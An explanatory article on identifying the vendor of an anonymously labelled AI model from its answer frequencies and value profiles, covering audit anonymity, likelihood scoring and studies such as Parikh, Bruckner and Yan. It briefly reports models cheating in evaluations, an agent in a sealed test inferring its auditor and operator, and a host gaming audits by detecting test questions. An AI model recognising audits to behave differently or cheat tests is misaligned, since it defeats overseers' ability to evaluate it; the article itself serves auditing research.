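# Can an anonymous AI model's vendor be identified from its behaviour, and what hides it in an audit?

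## What does an audit hide when it gives a model an anonymous label?

Organisations that test AI models sometimes publish the results under anonymous labels, which replace the name of a model or of the company that made it. On 20 May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI for dangerous capabilities, published its first technical results. They covered five large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), which AISI called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

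Readers still learned a fair amount about each colour-coded model. Major labs had released all five, and the public was already using them. Purple and Blue completed 20 to 40% of short software tasks, while Green completed less than 10%. Yellow gave incomplete answers to science questions more often than the other models or the human experts did. Green complied with up to 28% of one private set of harmful requests when AISI made no attempt to trick it. AISI withheld the companies, product names and version numbers without giving a reason, though it sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model. AISI's *Fourth progress report*, published the same day, added that the tests took place in April 2024. People immediately began guessing which models had been tested, and Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* quoted the BBC's technology editor, Zoe Kleinman, who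 doubted that GPT-4o or Google's Project Astra was among the five.

AISI, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, now regularly publishes results under the models' own names. Its website lists evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, compares models from competing companies on how often they tried to cheat in tests and whether they admitted it afterwards.

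AISI still uses anonymous labels, though. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which was meant to show general trends and "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers", describes an unnamed "Model B" whose safeguards took experts about 40 times more effort to defeat than those of a system from six months earlier or later. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's tests of how easily monitors can catch a misbehaving AI. One model in those tests appears under the codename DERWENT, beside others with their real names. AISI has not disclosed whose it is, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

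### Vendor, model, version, endpoint

An anonymous label can hide the vendor, the model and the version. The vendor is the company that trained the model and offers it, such as Anthropic. The model is the product, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version is one release of that product, with its own weights (the numbers that training produces). The "upgraded" Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a second version released under the same name, so a product name doesn't always identify the version.

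An endpoint is an address through which people can query a model. The company behind it may be a host, which runs a model that another company, the vendor, trained. Several hosts may run endpoints for the same model. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested 104 endpoints for only 14 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to hosts. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) notes that marketplaces also often list the same weights under several names, for example as a dated snapshot and as a rolling "latest" edition.

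Identifying a model's vendor is usually easier than identifying its version, partly because a correct guess at the version also gives the right vendor, and a wrong guess may still land on another model from the same company. Parikh's main experiment recorded how 94 models answered questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a smell", and used those records to identify which model had produced a fresh set of answers. With five answers, the method picked the exact model 28.1% of the time and the right family 39.9% of the time. With forty answers, the figures were 92.5% and 96.0%.

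Two cautions apply before reading "family" as "vendor". A family is a lineage of models with shared ancestry, and companies sometimes build on each other's work. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model, yet its nearest match in Parikh's data is a Qwen model, from a different vendor. (Parikh adds that this resemblance does not prove descent.)

The other caution is that the 96% comes from a test in which the true model was always in the collection. Bruckner tried a harder task, removing each model in turn and guessing its family from the remaining model that behaved most like it. The guess was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. Bruckner used different questions and a different scoring rule, so comparing the two studies does not show exactly how much accuracy drops when the true model is missing. Still, a guess about the maker of a brand-new model deserves much less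 trust than the 96% suggests.

### Who is not supposed to know

Auditors have different reasons for hiding a model's identity from different parties. They may want to hide it from readers of the published report, from the human raters who score answers, from an AI judge (a language model that does the same scoring), from their own analysts or, in a somewhat different sense, from the audited vendor.

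The first reason to hide a model's name is impartiality, since a rater who sees that an answer comes from a famous company may score it higher or lower. To prevent this, the auditor has to hide the name before scoring from human raters, AI judges and any analyst who decides how to treat doubtful cases. Parikh did this in a second experiment, sending questions to ten models under random code names and recording guesses about the models' identities before anyone read the key. A label added to the published report does nothing for impartiality because the scoring is already finished. AISI used both human graders and an automated grader in 2024, and labelling the models by colour in its charts could not have changed the grades they had already given. Voting leaderboards do the opposite, hiding the names while people compare two answers and revealing them after the vote.

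An anonymous label can also hide from the reader whether a vendor cooperated. AISI depends on companies' goodwill for early access to their models. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported a criticism from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that under the voluntary system AISI could only get access to models if the companies agreed. Companies can still refuse. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Governments can interfere too. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI, then dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

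As far as the reports show, none of these disputes was about naming. A company would plausibly give access more readily to an auditor who promises not to name it, but this is an inference, and AISI's history fits it poorly, because AISI was publishing named pre-release results within six months of using the colour labels.

An anonymous label meant to avoid commercial or legal harm also hides the vendor from readers, who here include customers, competitors and lawyers. A complaint that "Green" complies with harmful requests would not lose any company a contract, but naming the company might, and if the complaint were wrong the auditor could face a legal claim. In two 2024 statements, AISI gave related reasons for withholding findings but did not apply them to vendors' names. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) announced that AISI would publish only a selection of results,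 with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. In November 2024, AISI repeated that it could not release everything because the results often contain sensitive material.

The last reason is to stop a vendor from recognising that an audit is under way. A vendor or host that can spot the auditor's questions can treat them specially. Bruckner describes a dishonest host that serves customers a cheap substitute but sends any known test question to the genuine model, so that the audit comes back clean. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Here the auditor has to be hidden. An anonymous label in the final report doesn't help, because the vendor already knows which model it runs. An AI agent inside the test can also identify the auditor. In April 2026 AISI placed an agent in a sealed test environment on its own research platform,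 and despite AISI's precautions the agent worked out the organisation's name and inferred the identity of a human operator.

Because the observers hold different information, a scheme can succeed against one and fail against another. Parikh's audit of OpenRouter is an example. It found an endpoint that served Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The paper's text names no third-party host, and an appendix lists the endpoints by model and letter, so someone who reads only the paper cannot identify the host. But the transcripts Parikh released with the paper identify the host behind each endpoint.

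### The vocabulary of identification

Someone trying to find out who made Red would work from its behavioural distribution, meaning how often it gives each possible answer, choice or kind of response over many trials. Asked a hundred times to name a smell, Red might answer "petrichor" sixty times and "lavender" forty. If the responses express values, such as putting honesty before kindness, the distribution is a value profile. A fingerprint is any pattern in behaviour that is stable and distinctive enough to identify a model.

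To identify Red, the investigator needs to compare its behaviour with a reference profile, which is the distribution of a known model's behaviour, collected in advance. For example, the investigator could ask a known Claude model the same smell question a hundred times and record its answers.

- In closed-set identification the investigator has a fixed list of known models and picks the one that fits best, as in "Red is one of these 94; which?"
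- Open-set identification allows for the true model being absent from the list, so "none of these" must be a possible answer. If Red came from a company that nobody had profiled, a closed-set method would name the wrong model anyway.
- Verification tests a single claim, namely whether an endpoint serves the one model it claims to serve. A customer who pays for Llama 4 Maverick and checks that the answers look like Maverick's is doing verification.

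Identification can do damage even when it only narrows the list of possible vendors. The anonymity set is the group of vendors that could still be behind a label, given everything the observer knows, and ordinary facts can shrink it before anyone analyses an answer. AISI's remark that "major labs" had released its five models left a fairly short list of candidates, and the April test date ruled out any model released later. The set also differs between observers, because developers know things that outside readers don't. Each developer received the detailed findings on its own model, so a developer that recognised its numbers under Blue, and had only one model in the test, could rule itself out for the other four colours.

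Linkage means knowing that several answers or results belong to the same anonymous model, so their evidence can be combined. AISI used the same five colours throughout, so a reader could connect Green's weak score on software tasks with its 28% compliance with harmful requests. Using new codes for each chart would have broken that link, but it would also have made the report much less useful. Parikh's accuracy rose from 28.1% with five answers to 92.5% with forty, and the method could pool the forty only because it treated them as coming from one source.

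### Anyone can query a public model

The main difficulty for an anonymous audit is that the auditor controls the model's name but not the model. Anyone who buys access from the vendor can build a reference profile without the vendor's permission or a view of the weights, and doing so costs little. Bruckner profiled 165 models for $34.44, about 21 cents each. Parikh audited OpenRouter for $7.20, asking each endpoint 96 questions four times each.

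The problem is worst in a production audit, which examines an AI system as real users encounter it, through its live service or its logs. Such a system usually runs on a model that outsiders can also query, even if they cannot see the instructions a business has added.

An outsider might have been able to identify the five models that AISI labelled only by colour. All five were publicly available at the time of the tests, and so was some of the test material, including 83 hacking puzzles written for high-school students and 12 for university students. A reader could have run the likely candidates on these 95 puzzles and compared the scores with AISI's chart. This might not have worked, because the chart gives only the share of puzzles each model solved, not its answers, and two models of similar ability could easily score alike. The reader could not have repeated the rest of the evaluation,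 because AISI kept its roughly 600 science questions private and designed its own attacks on the safeguards.

An unreleased model is harder to identify because outsiders can't sample it. They can at most compare its published results with those of earlier models in the same family, and judging by Bruckner's 59.5%, that comparison may be unreliable even with many answers. Once the model is released, anyone can build the missing profile and compare it with whatever the auditor published under the codename.

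## How do answer frequencies single out one model?

An investigator can match an anonymous model with a known one using little more than counting and addition. They ask the anonymous model some questions, look up how often each known model gave the same answers, and pick the known model most likely to give that whole set of answers.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose an investigator asks each of two known models, A and B, eight times to name a smell. A answers "petrichor" six times and "lavender" twice, while B answers "lavender" all eight times. An anonymous model then answers "petrichor". This points to A, but it doesn't rule out B, because eight tries are too few to show that B never gives that answer.

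The probability of a whole series of answers under one profile is the product of the probabilities of the single answers. Long products of small numbers are awkward, so investigators add up logarithms instead, which gives the same ranking. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh scores each candidate model $m$ as

$$\text{score}(m) = \sum_{i} \ln \frac{k_i + 0.1}{n_i + 0.1\,V_i}$$

and the candidate with the highest score wins. The sum runs over the anonymous model's answers, numbered $i$. When Parikh built the profile of $m$, that model answered the question behind answer $i$ a total of $n_i$ times, and $k_i$ of those replies were the same as answer $i$. $V_i$ is the number of different answers that all the models together gave to the question, plus one.

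Without the two 0.1s, the fraction would be the share of $m$'s tries that gave the answer. A share of zero has a logarithm of minus infinity, so one answer that B never gave in its eight tries would eliminate B, whatever the other answers were. Adding 0.1 (a step called smoothing) treats every possible answer as if it had turned up an extra tenth of a time. If the models had named 30 different smells in total, the smoothed probability of "petrichor" would be 6.1/11.1, or 55%, for A and 0.1/11.1, or 0.9%, for B. One "petrichor" would therefore favour A by 61 to 1, while one "lavender" would favour B by only about 4 to 1.

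The amount of smoothing matters little as long as it is small. Parikh got the same accuracy with 0.01, but adding a full 1 lowered it by about five percentage points. This is probably because a profile holds only eight answers per question, so adding 1 for each of 31 possibilities would outweigh the real answers. B answered "lavender" every time, yet its estimated probability of giving that answer would be only 23%.

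Parikh's method fits nothing beyond these counts, so the investigator can add a new model by sampling it once, and anyone who doubts a verdict can look up the answers behind it. The order of the answers doesn't affect the score, so a table of counts works as well as a full log.

### Small differences add up

The smell example is an easy case because A and B seldom give the same answer. Suppose instead that one model answers "blue" 70% of the time when asked for a colour, another does so 50% of the time, and the investigator records every other colour as "not blue". Each "blue" then favours the first model by a factor of 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. Each "not blue" favours the other model by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. If the answers really come from the 70% model, the average evidence per answer is

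$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.082 \text{ nats.}$$

A nat is the unit of evidence when using natural logarithms, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Statisticians call the average the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how strongly, on average, an answer favours the true model over a particular rival, and it is zero only when the two models have identical distributions. It also depends on which model is the true one. If the answers came from the 50% model, they would average 0.087 nats each.

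An answer that gives 0.082 nats of evidence shifts the odds by only 9%, and ten such answers give odds of about 2.3 to 1. But evidence from independent answers adds up, so 100 answers give 8.2 nats on average, or odds of about 3,700 to 1.

That figure is for a typical run, but results vary by chance. In about 2% of runs, the 70% model would answer "blue" 60 or fewer times out of 100, and the score would pick the wrong model. With 400 answers, the score would pick the wrong model in fewer than one in ten thousand runs.

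The 100 answers can come from different questions. Ten questions with a gap of this size, asked ten times each, give the same total, so a long record of behaviour can identify a model even if no single line looks distinctive.

### Answers that depend on one another

The calculation assumes that a given model's answers are independent of one another. If they are correlated, the sum counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose the 100 colour answers are 20 fresh answers, each repeated five times. The real evidence is then about 1.6 nats, or odds of 5 to 1, but the formula still adds up 100 terms and gives odds of 3,700 to 1 on average. The top-ranked model may well be the right one, but the calculated odds are far too high.

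A host could cause this problem by storing a reply and resending it whenever the same question comes in. Bruckner checked his data for signs of this. A model had given the same answer every time in 2,040 cases, but only 14 of those also had unusually quick replies, and none was quick enough to suggest a stored answer.

A mismatch between the profile and the deployment can cause a similar problem. If a business adds an instruction that was absent when the investigator built the profile, the instruction may push many answers in the same direction. Asking more questions then won't average out the error.

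### How many answers it takes

Parikh's questions come from an earlier survey, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), which asked 105 models 96 short questions, eight times each, always in a fresh conversation. The models agreed surprisingly often. When asked to name a tree, they answered "oak" 95% of the time, and for 28 of the 96 questions a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses.

Answers that depart from the consensus are useful for identifying a model because they tend to recur. Claude Fable 5, for example, named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs. An answer of "oak" is nearly worthless because it is about equally probable under almost every profile.

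Few of these departures are unique to one model, so identifying a model depends on its combination of answers. Models that don't give the most common answer mostly give the same second choice (mustard makes up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup), and 27 of the 105 models gave no answer that was unique to them.

For *Forty Questions*, Parikh used the 94 models with the most complete records. He built each model's profile from six of its eight answers to each question, then tried to identify the model from the other two. A random guess would be right 1.1% of the time.

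| Questions | Exact model, one answer each | Exact model, two answers each | Family, one answer each | Family, two answers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% | 39.9% | 53.0% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% | 63.6% | 76.2% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% | 84.9% | 94.1% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 99.1% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Accuracy depends mostly on the total number of answers. Spreading forty answers over forty questions instead of twenty raises it only slightly, from 90.7% to 92.5%. With few answers, most wrong guesses are models from another family, but with all 96 questions, every remaining mistake is between models in the same family. Such mistakes usually don't matter to someone who only wants to know the vendor.

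Choosing the questions well helps somewhat. Parikh had a program pick the most informative ones, and ten of these, asked twice each, identified the model 81.1% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ten random questions. But when he repeated the selection on the other half of the data, only four of the first ten picks were the same (bird, dessert, landmark and reptile). Random sets of forty questions, asked once each, identified the model between 89% and 94% of the time. So it seems an auditor couldn't make a model anonymous by dropping a small group of revealing questions.

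The scoring rule made a bigger difference. Parikh compared the likelihood score with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answer in common). With one answer to each of forty questions, the likelihood score identified the exact model 92% of the time, compared with 65% for the Jensen–Shannon distance. Counting how many answers matched each model's most common answer was right 76% of the time, but this method ignores the less common answers that often distinguish two models.

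The distance does badly here because one answer per question gives a very poor estimate of a distribution. The likelihood score doesn't require that estimate, since it is computed only from how probable each answer is under the known profiles. With two answers per question, the distance improves to 84.6%, compared with 96.9% for the likelihood score.

### Another host, a system prompt, a later month

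In these tests, the answers to be identified came from the same collection runs as the profiles. A real investigator would compare answers from different days, and perhaps from different hosts and under different instructions.

Parikh ran a blinded test of whether models can still be identified when the host changes. He queried ten models, under random code names, through DeepInfra and compared their answers with profiles collected through OpenRouter. With two answers to each of the 93 to 96 questions, he identified all ten. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the identification rate runs from 69% to 100%. OpenRouter uses DeepInfra as one of its hosts, so some of the reference answers may also have come from DeepInfra.

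With only the best twenty questions, he identified eight of the ten. In one miss, the true model came second by 0.3 nats, practically a tie. In the other, it came third, 5.9 nats behind the winner. The scores should not be read as literal odds, because 5.9 nats would then mean odds of about 365 to 1 against the right answer.

Changing the host noticeably changes a model's answers, but usually much less than changing the model does. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts, each pair running the same model, and found a median Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.227 between the two hosts' answers. Two halves of one model's own answers typically differed by 0.140, and two different models by 0.463. In 10 of the 34 pairs, however, the hosts differed by more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models did.

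A system prompt, the standing instruction that a business gives a model before any user's message, reduces identification accuracy more. Parikh asked fourteen models 31 questions, twice each, and tried to match each model to one of all 94 profiles. With no system prompt, on a later day than the original collection, his accuracy was 98%. It was 89% with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and 86% with an instruction to be a friendly assistant called Ava. Doubling the number of answers raised these last two figures to 94% and 91%.

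Each prompt is a single sentence unrelated to trees or cheeses. A real product's instructions may run to several pages and specify a tone, which topics to cover and what to avoid. They could easily shift the answers more than the Ava prompt did, and Parikh's figures don't show by how much. Still, the method seems to work on ordinary live services. When Parikh audited 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, some of which added text of their own, 92 matched the model they were listed as.

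The profiles also changed little over time. After gaps of a few weeks to three months, the fourteen models' favourite answers matched the earlier ones on 89% of questions. Two halves of a single day's answers matched on 84%, but each half contained fewer answers. This check is coarse because it compares only the favourite answers.

An earlier paper, *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), addressed the problem of unknown instructions directly. It sent eight specially written queries to each model and trained a small neural network to recognise the models from their free-text replies. It collected the training replies under many different system prompts and sampling settings, then tested the network under new ones. The network identified the correct model out of 42 versions 95.3% of the time, and about 90% of the time with only the first three queries.

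LLMmap therefore needs far fewer queries than Parikh's method and is built to tolerate system prompts. However, it has to be trained first, and nobody can check its verdict by looking up counts in a table. The two accuracy figures don't show which method is better, because the studies used different models and LLMmap had fewer than half as many to choose from.

### Testing a claimed name

Bruckner worked mainly on verification. He gave 165 models ten simple tasks, such as naming a random number or a favourite colour, or flipping a coin, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Most models answered each of the 40 combinations of task and language 30 times.

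The models favoured particular answers when asked to choose at random. Asked in English for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while GPT-4o divided its answers among 42, 37 and 57.

Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between them, then did the same with halves from different models. The distance works better here than in Parikh's experiment because there are many answers to each question. An auditor would accept a claimed name whenever the distance falls below some threshold. Lowering the threshold accepts fewer false claims but rejects more genuine models. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, both were 7.3%.

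Whether 7.3% is good enough depends on the use. A customer who suspects that a host has swapped one particular model for another can test this reasonably well with some very short queries. But someone who tried to identify an anonymous model by running the same test against every name on Bruckner's list would, on average, wrongly accept about 12 of the 164 other models. Identification methods instead pick the closest match, which is a better way to search.

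Verification needs few questions. The error rate was 23.3% with one combination of task and language, 10.6% with eight, and 9.5% with sixteen. Using all forty lowered it by only about two more percentage points.

In Bruckner's family test, he removed each model and guessed its family from its nearest neighbour. The guesses were right 59.5% of the time overall, but accuracy varied widely, from 90% for GPT models and 83% for GLM models (from the Chinese company Z.ai) to 58% for Claude models and 55% for Gemini models. The overall figure is low partly because seventeen models from unrelated companies shared the label "other", and there is no reason why they should resemble one another. Among the models that belonged to a real family, the guess was right about 66% of the time.

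His results also leave out models that can't answer without reasoning first, which are a growing share of the market. He excluded them because he wanted each model's immediate response. Parikh left the reasoning settings at their defaults, so his figures are the better guide for those models.

### Questions without a right answer

Ordinary test questions don't distinguish models well because capable models tend to give the same correct answer. Suppose two models get 90% and 85% of a test's questions right, and we record only whether each answer was right. Each question then gives 0.011 nats of evidence on average, so 100 questions give odds of about 3 to 1. The colour question, where the rates are 70% and 50%, gives more than seven times as much evidence per answer.

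Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, showed that a question's wording can affect whether the answers distinguish one model from another. They gave four models the same list of six animals and asked which was the most iconic symbol of Africa. All four chose the lion in 20 tries out of 20, so the answers could not tell them apart. When the researchers kept the list but changed the question to "Choose one African animal", the models' answers differed.

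How well answer frequencies distinguish models also depends on the list of options. When asked to choose a classic shape for the player tokens of a board game, all four models always picked the meeple, a small wooden figure. When Yan and colleagues removed the meeple from the list, each model had a different second choice.

| Model | African animal (20 tries) | Game token without the meeple (20 tries) |
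|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | giraffe 20 | knight 19, cube 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | elephant 18, giraffe 2 | thimble 20 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | zebra 17, lion 3 | cone 19, cube 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | lion 20 | car 20 |

Yan and colleagues smooth the counts by adding 1 to each option. With these counts smoothed that way, a single "giraffe" is 21 times as likely to come from GPT-5.6 Luna as from Kimi K2.6. That is about 3 nats of evidence, as much as 37 answers to the colour question provide.

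To turn this into a procedure, they had language models write 275 candidate questions and asked seven models to list possible answers to each. They kept the 30 questions on which the models' lists overlapped least. Another language model then removed options from each question, round by round, keeping a change when it made the seven models easier to tell apart. This raised the average accuracy of telling the seven models apart with a single question from 47.2% to 67.2%.

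The case against factual questions rests mostly on reasoning and on examples like the lion, because Yan and colleagues did not run a set of them for comparison. The closest they came to a direct test was comparing the top and bottom of the ranking. All seven models had listed the same possible answers for each of the bottom five questions. Before any options were removed, a single question from the bottom five identified the model 29.9% of the time on average, compared with 47.0% for one from the top five.

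The main experiment covered 25 models from ten families and used the same kind of likelihood score as Parikh's. Five questions, answered once each, identified the model 91.7% of the time, and ten questions did so 99.0% of the time. Grok 4.5 was the hardest to identify, at 93.4% with ten questions, but nearly all the errors mistook it for Grok 4.6, which would still have revealed the vendor. The questions worked almost as well on the eighteen models whose choices had not guided the removal of options (98.8%) as on the seven whose choices Yan and colleagues had sampled for that purpose (99.7%).

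Parikh needed far more than ten answers to approach 99%. But he had 94 candidates instead of 25, built each profile from six answers per question instead of 50, and let the models answer freely instead of offering options chosen to make their answers differ. The two studies don't show how much each difference contributed. However, with five questions, Yan and colleagues' accuracy rose from 96.1% to 98.2% when they increased the reference answers per profile from 30 to 95.

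The tuned questions also worked when the models ran inside agent programs, which give a model tools and their own instructions. Yan and colleagues tested seven models in four of these programs and compared the answers with a single set of profiles. Ten answers identified the model 94.1% of the time, and thirty answers 99.7%. The weakest combination was Claude Sonnet 5 in the agent OpenClaw, at 67.1% with ten answers and 96.5% with thirty. OpenClaw adds a notice that outside content is untrusted, which may have changed the model's choices. These tests were easier than the main experiment because they had only seven candidates.

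A change of task had less effect. With profiles from a neutral setting, ten questions identified the model 99.1% of the time during a weather query and 98.9% during a flight query. Answers to a single question could still change a lot, but the other questions made up for it. Asked to choose a museum exhibit, MiniMax M3 picked the dinosaur in 24 of 51 tries in the neutral setting, but during the flight task it chose something to do with space nine times out of ten.

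Asking several questions in one message caused more trouble. When Yan and colleagues sent ten questions at once and compared the answers with profiles built from single questions, accuracy fell from 87.1% after one batch to 72.9% after two, as one would expect if the answers in a batch influence each other in ways the profiles don't capture. When they built the profiles from batches too, accuracy after two batches rose to 99.7%. So an investigator should collect reference answers in the same format as the anonymous ones, which is only possible if the audit's format is known.

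### When the true model may be missing

All the accuracy figures for Parikh's method come from closed-set tests, and he did not test any way of rejecting the best match when it is poor.

Pasquini and colleagues tested a step that decides whether a set of replies comes from any model in the database, and it was right a little over 82% of the time. When they added a model to the database without retraining the network, LLMmap recognised it 81.2% of the time, well below the 95.3% in the closed-set test.

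Yan and colleagues removed the profiles of some of their 25 models and set a threshold for answering "unknown". They tested it with 20 models on the list, five missing, and all 30 questions. With a threshold meant to reject 5% of the listed models by mistake, the method answered "unknown" for 89.9% of the missing models and correctly named 94.7% of the listed ones. With a 10% target, those figures were 94.5% and 89.8%. With a 1% target, the method correctly named 98.6% of the listed models but misidentified about a fifth of the missing ones as listed models.

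The 5% threshold also caught a larger share of the missing models when the list was shorter. It caught 97.9% with five models on the list and twenty missing, compared with 89.9% when the list had twenty. A longer list is more likely to include the true model, but when it doesn't, it is also more likely to include a similar one.

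## Do values and choices identify the vendor when writing style is removed?

An auditor can publish only a model's choices or the values it favoured, so that readers can't recognise its writing style, meaning its habits of wording, length and formatting. The vendor stays anonymous only if those choices or values don't reveal it.

Studies of model values often find that vendors differ on average, for example that Anthropic's models flatter users less than Meta's do. But two vendors' models can differ on average and still overlap too much for anyone to tell which model gave a particular set of answers. A profile that reliably identifies one Claude model also may not identify the next one. To identify a vendor across its releases, an investigator needs traits that the vendor's models share with one another but not with other companies' models.

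### Two ways to measure values

One way to measure a model's values is to look at what it tells real users. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for judgement as well as facts, then had a Claude model list the values behind Claude's side of each conversation. They counted as a value any normative consideration that seemed to shape the response. For example, if a user complained that a job didn't suit them, the labelling model might label a suggestion to reshape the role "personal agency" and a suggestion to use the job to learn new skills "professional growth".

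Huang and colleagues identified 3,307 different values, which they grouped into 266 clusters, then 26 categories and 5 broad domains. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Three quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04% of conversations, so any particular one of these would probably not appear in a log of a thousand conversations.

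A profile like this depends on the users as well as the model. Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" unusually often when people asked for relationship advice, and when it supported a user's values, it expressed one of the same values about 20% of the time. An accounting firm and a dating service could therefore run the same model and get different profiles. The profile also depends on the labeller. Huang and colleagues warn that a Claude model doing the labelling may be inclined to find helpfulness in Claude's answers. They measured only Claude models, so their data can't show which values are particular to Anthropic.

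The other way is to put every model in the same difficult situation. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, drew 150,000 random pairs of values from Huang and colleagues' list and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user meets the board in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. A model can do exactly as the user asks or protect the business from a bad decision, but it can't fully do both.

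The researchers also made versions in which the user already leans towards one of the values, bringing the total to more than 410,000 scenarios, about 300,000 of them different enough to count separately. Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 6 (strongly favours the value) to 0 (strongly opposes it), and an automated step scored every model's answer on that scale.

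Zhang and colleagues then selected 43,960 scenarios in which the twelve models' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of at least 1.5 on one of the two values. For these, Claude 4 Opus named the values that each model expressed more distinctively than the others, and software sorted them into Huang and colleagues' 26 categories. A model's value profile is its count in each category.

### Which values separated the vendors

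The profiles differed by vendor on many of the categories. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, while OpenAI's models leaned towards efficiency and technical excellence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 more often expressed emotional depth and critical thinking. The vendors did not clearly differ on business effectiveness, personal growth and wellbeing, or social equity and justice.

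Differences in values can help identify a model even when they don't separate vendors. Some models scored 4.5 times as high as others on values such as business effectiveness, but the high and low scorers didn't divide neatly by vendor.

The reported vendor differences are probably larger than an ordinary audit would find, because Zhang and colleagues built the profiles only from scenarios where the models disagreed and counted only the values that made a model stand out. They also left writing style in the answers that Claude 4 Opus read, so a terse reply in bullet points may look "efficient" whatever it recommends. Google and xAI each had only one model in the study, so the results can't show whether emotional depth is typical of Google or just of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

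Some individual answers look more promising as clues to the vendor. When a user asked for a letter in the voice of their late father, only three models, all Claude, declined to write as the father. When another user asked for a short sorting function for a programming assignment, three Claude models offered to teach the user instead of supplying the code. But only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did both, so neither habit was common to all Claude models.

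Models from the same company often disagreed. The five Claude models gave widely spread answers in 20,790 scenarios, and the five OpenAI models did so in 26,295. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet differed strongly from each other in 9,245. Part of that gap came from a separate filter that Anthropic ran with Claude 4 Opus to block dangerous biology requests. The filter also blocked harmless ones, such as a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Without it, the same weights would have produced a different profile.

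### How consistently the vendors rank

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) removes writing style by using a multiple-choice test. A model reads a short passage with four blanks and fills each one from a list of options, so it contributes no wording of its own. One blank measures a trait on a five-point scale, and the other three are decoys meant to hide the test's purpose.

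The current version of the paper covers 18 dimensions and 18 models from six organisations. On 14 dimensions, one end of the scale is a fault, such as overconfidence, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or false balance (treating two sides as equal when the evidence favours one). The other four measure which way a model leans on questions with no correct answer, for example about economic inequality or the future of humans and AI.

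Five of the organisations took part in every test. Bosnjakovic ranked them on each of the 14 fault dimensions, giving rank 1 to the organisation whose models showed the least of the fault. Anthropic's average rank was 1.64, OpenAI's 2.29, Mistral's 2.79, Google's 3.79 and Meta's 4.50. Kendall's *W* measures how well such rankings agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order every time):

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2\,(n^3 - n)}$$

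Here *m* is the number of rankings (14) and *n* is the number of organisations (5). The organisations' ranks add up to 23, 32, 39, 53 and 63, with an average of 42. The squared distances from that average add up to *S* = 1,032, which gives *W* = 0.527. Random rankings would give about 0.07 on average, so the organisations hold fairly steady positions.

The evidence is somewhat weaker than 14 separate dimensions would provide, because some of them overlap. Five measure forms of sycophancy, and false balance counts twice because Bosnjakovic reran it with new questions and the scale reversed. The second run does show that the order of vendors can survive a change of questions. OpenAI again did best, Anthropic came second and Meta came last.

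Bosnjakovic found no detectable common order on the directional opinions. *W* was 0.289 across the three dimensions with complete data, which is about what chance would produce. But with only three rankings, even a *W* of 0.527 would not have been statistically significant, so the data could easily have missed a moderate common order.

Organisations can be easier to tell apart when different dimensions rank them in different orders, provided the differences are real. If every dimension ranked them in the same order, the dimensions would largely repeat one another, and two organisations that were close on one would probably be close on all. There were real differences in opinions. After statistical correction, five pairs of organisations differed by at least a fifth of a standard deviation on economic inequality, and another five did so on the future of humans and AI. No pair differed by that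 much on Donald Trump's presidency.

A common order is most useful when an audit uses a new test that has no reference profiles. If "Model B" is the least sycophantic of five models from these organisations, Anthropic is a better guess than Meta. But this is only a guess, because the gaps between organisations are small compared with the variation among individual answers. The largest gap in the study was between Meta and OpenAI, on defensiveness about AI consciousness. Even there, a random Meta answer would score higher than a random OpenAI answer only about 67% of the time, counting ties as half.

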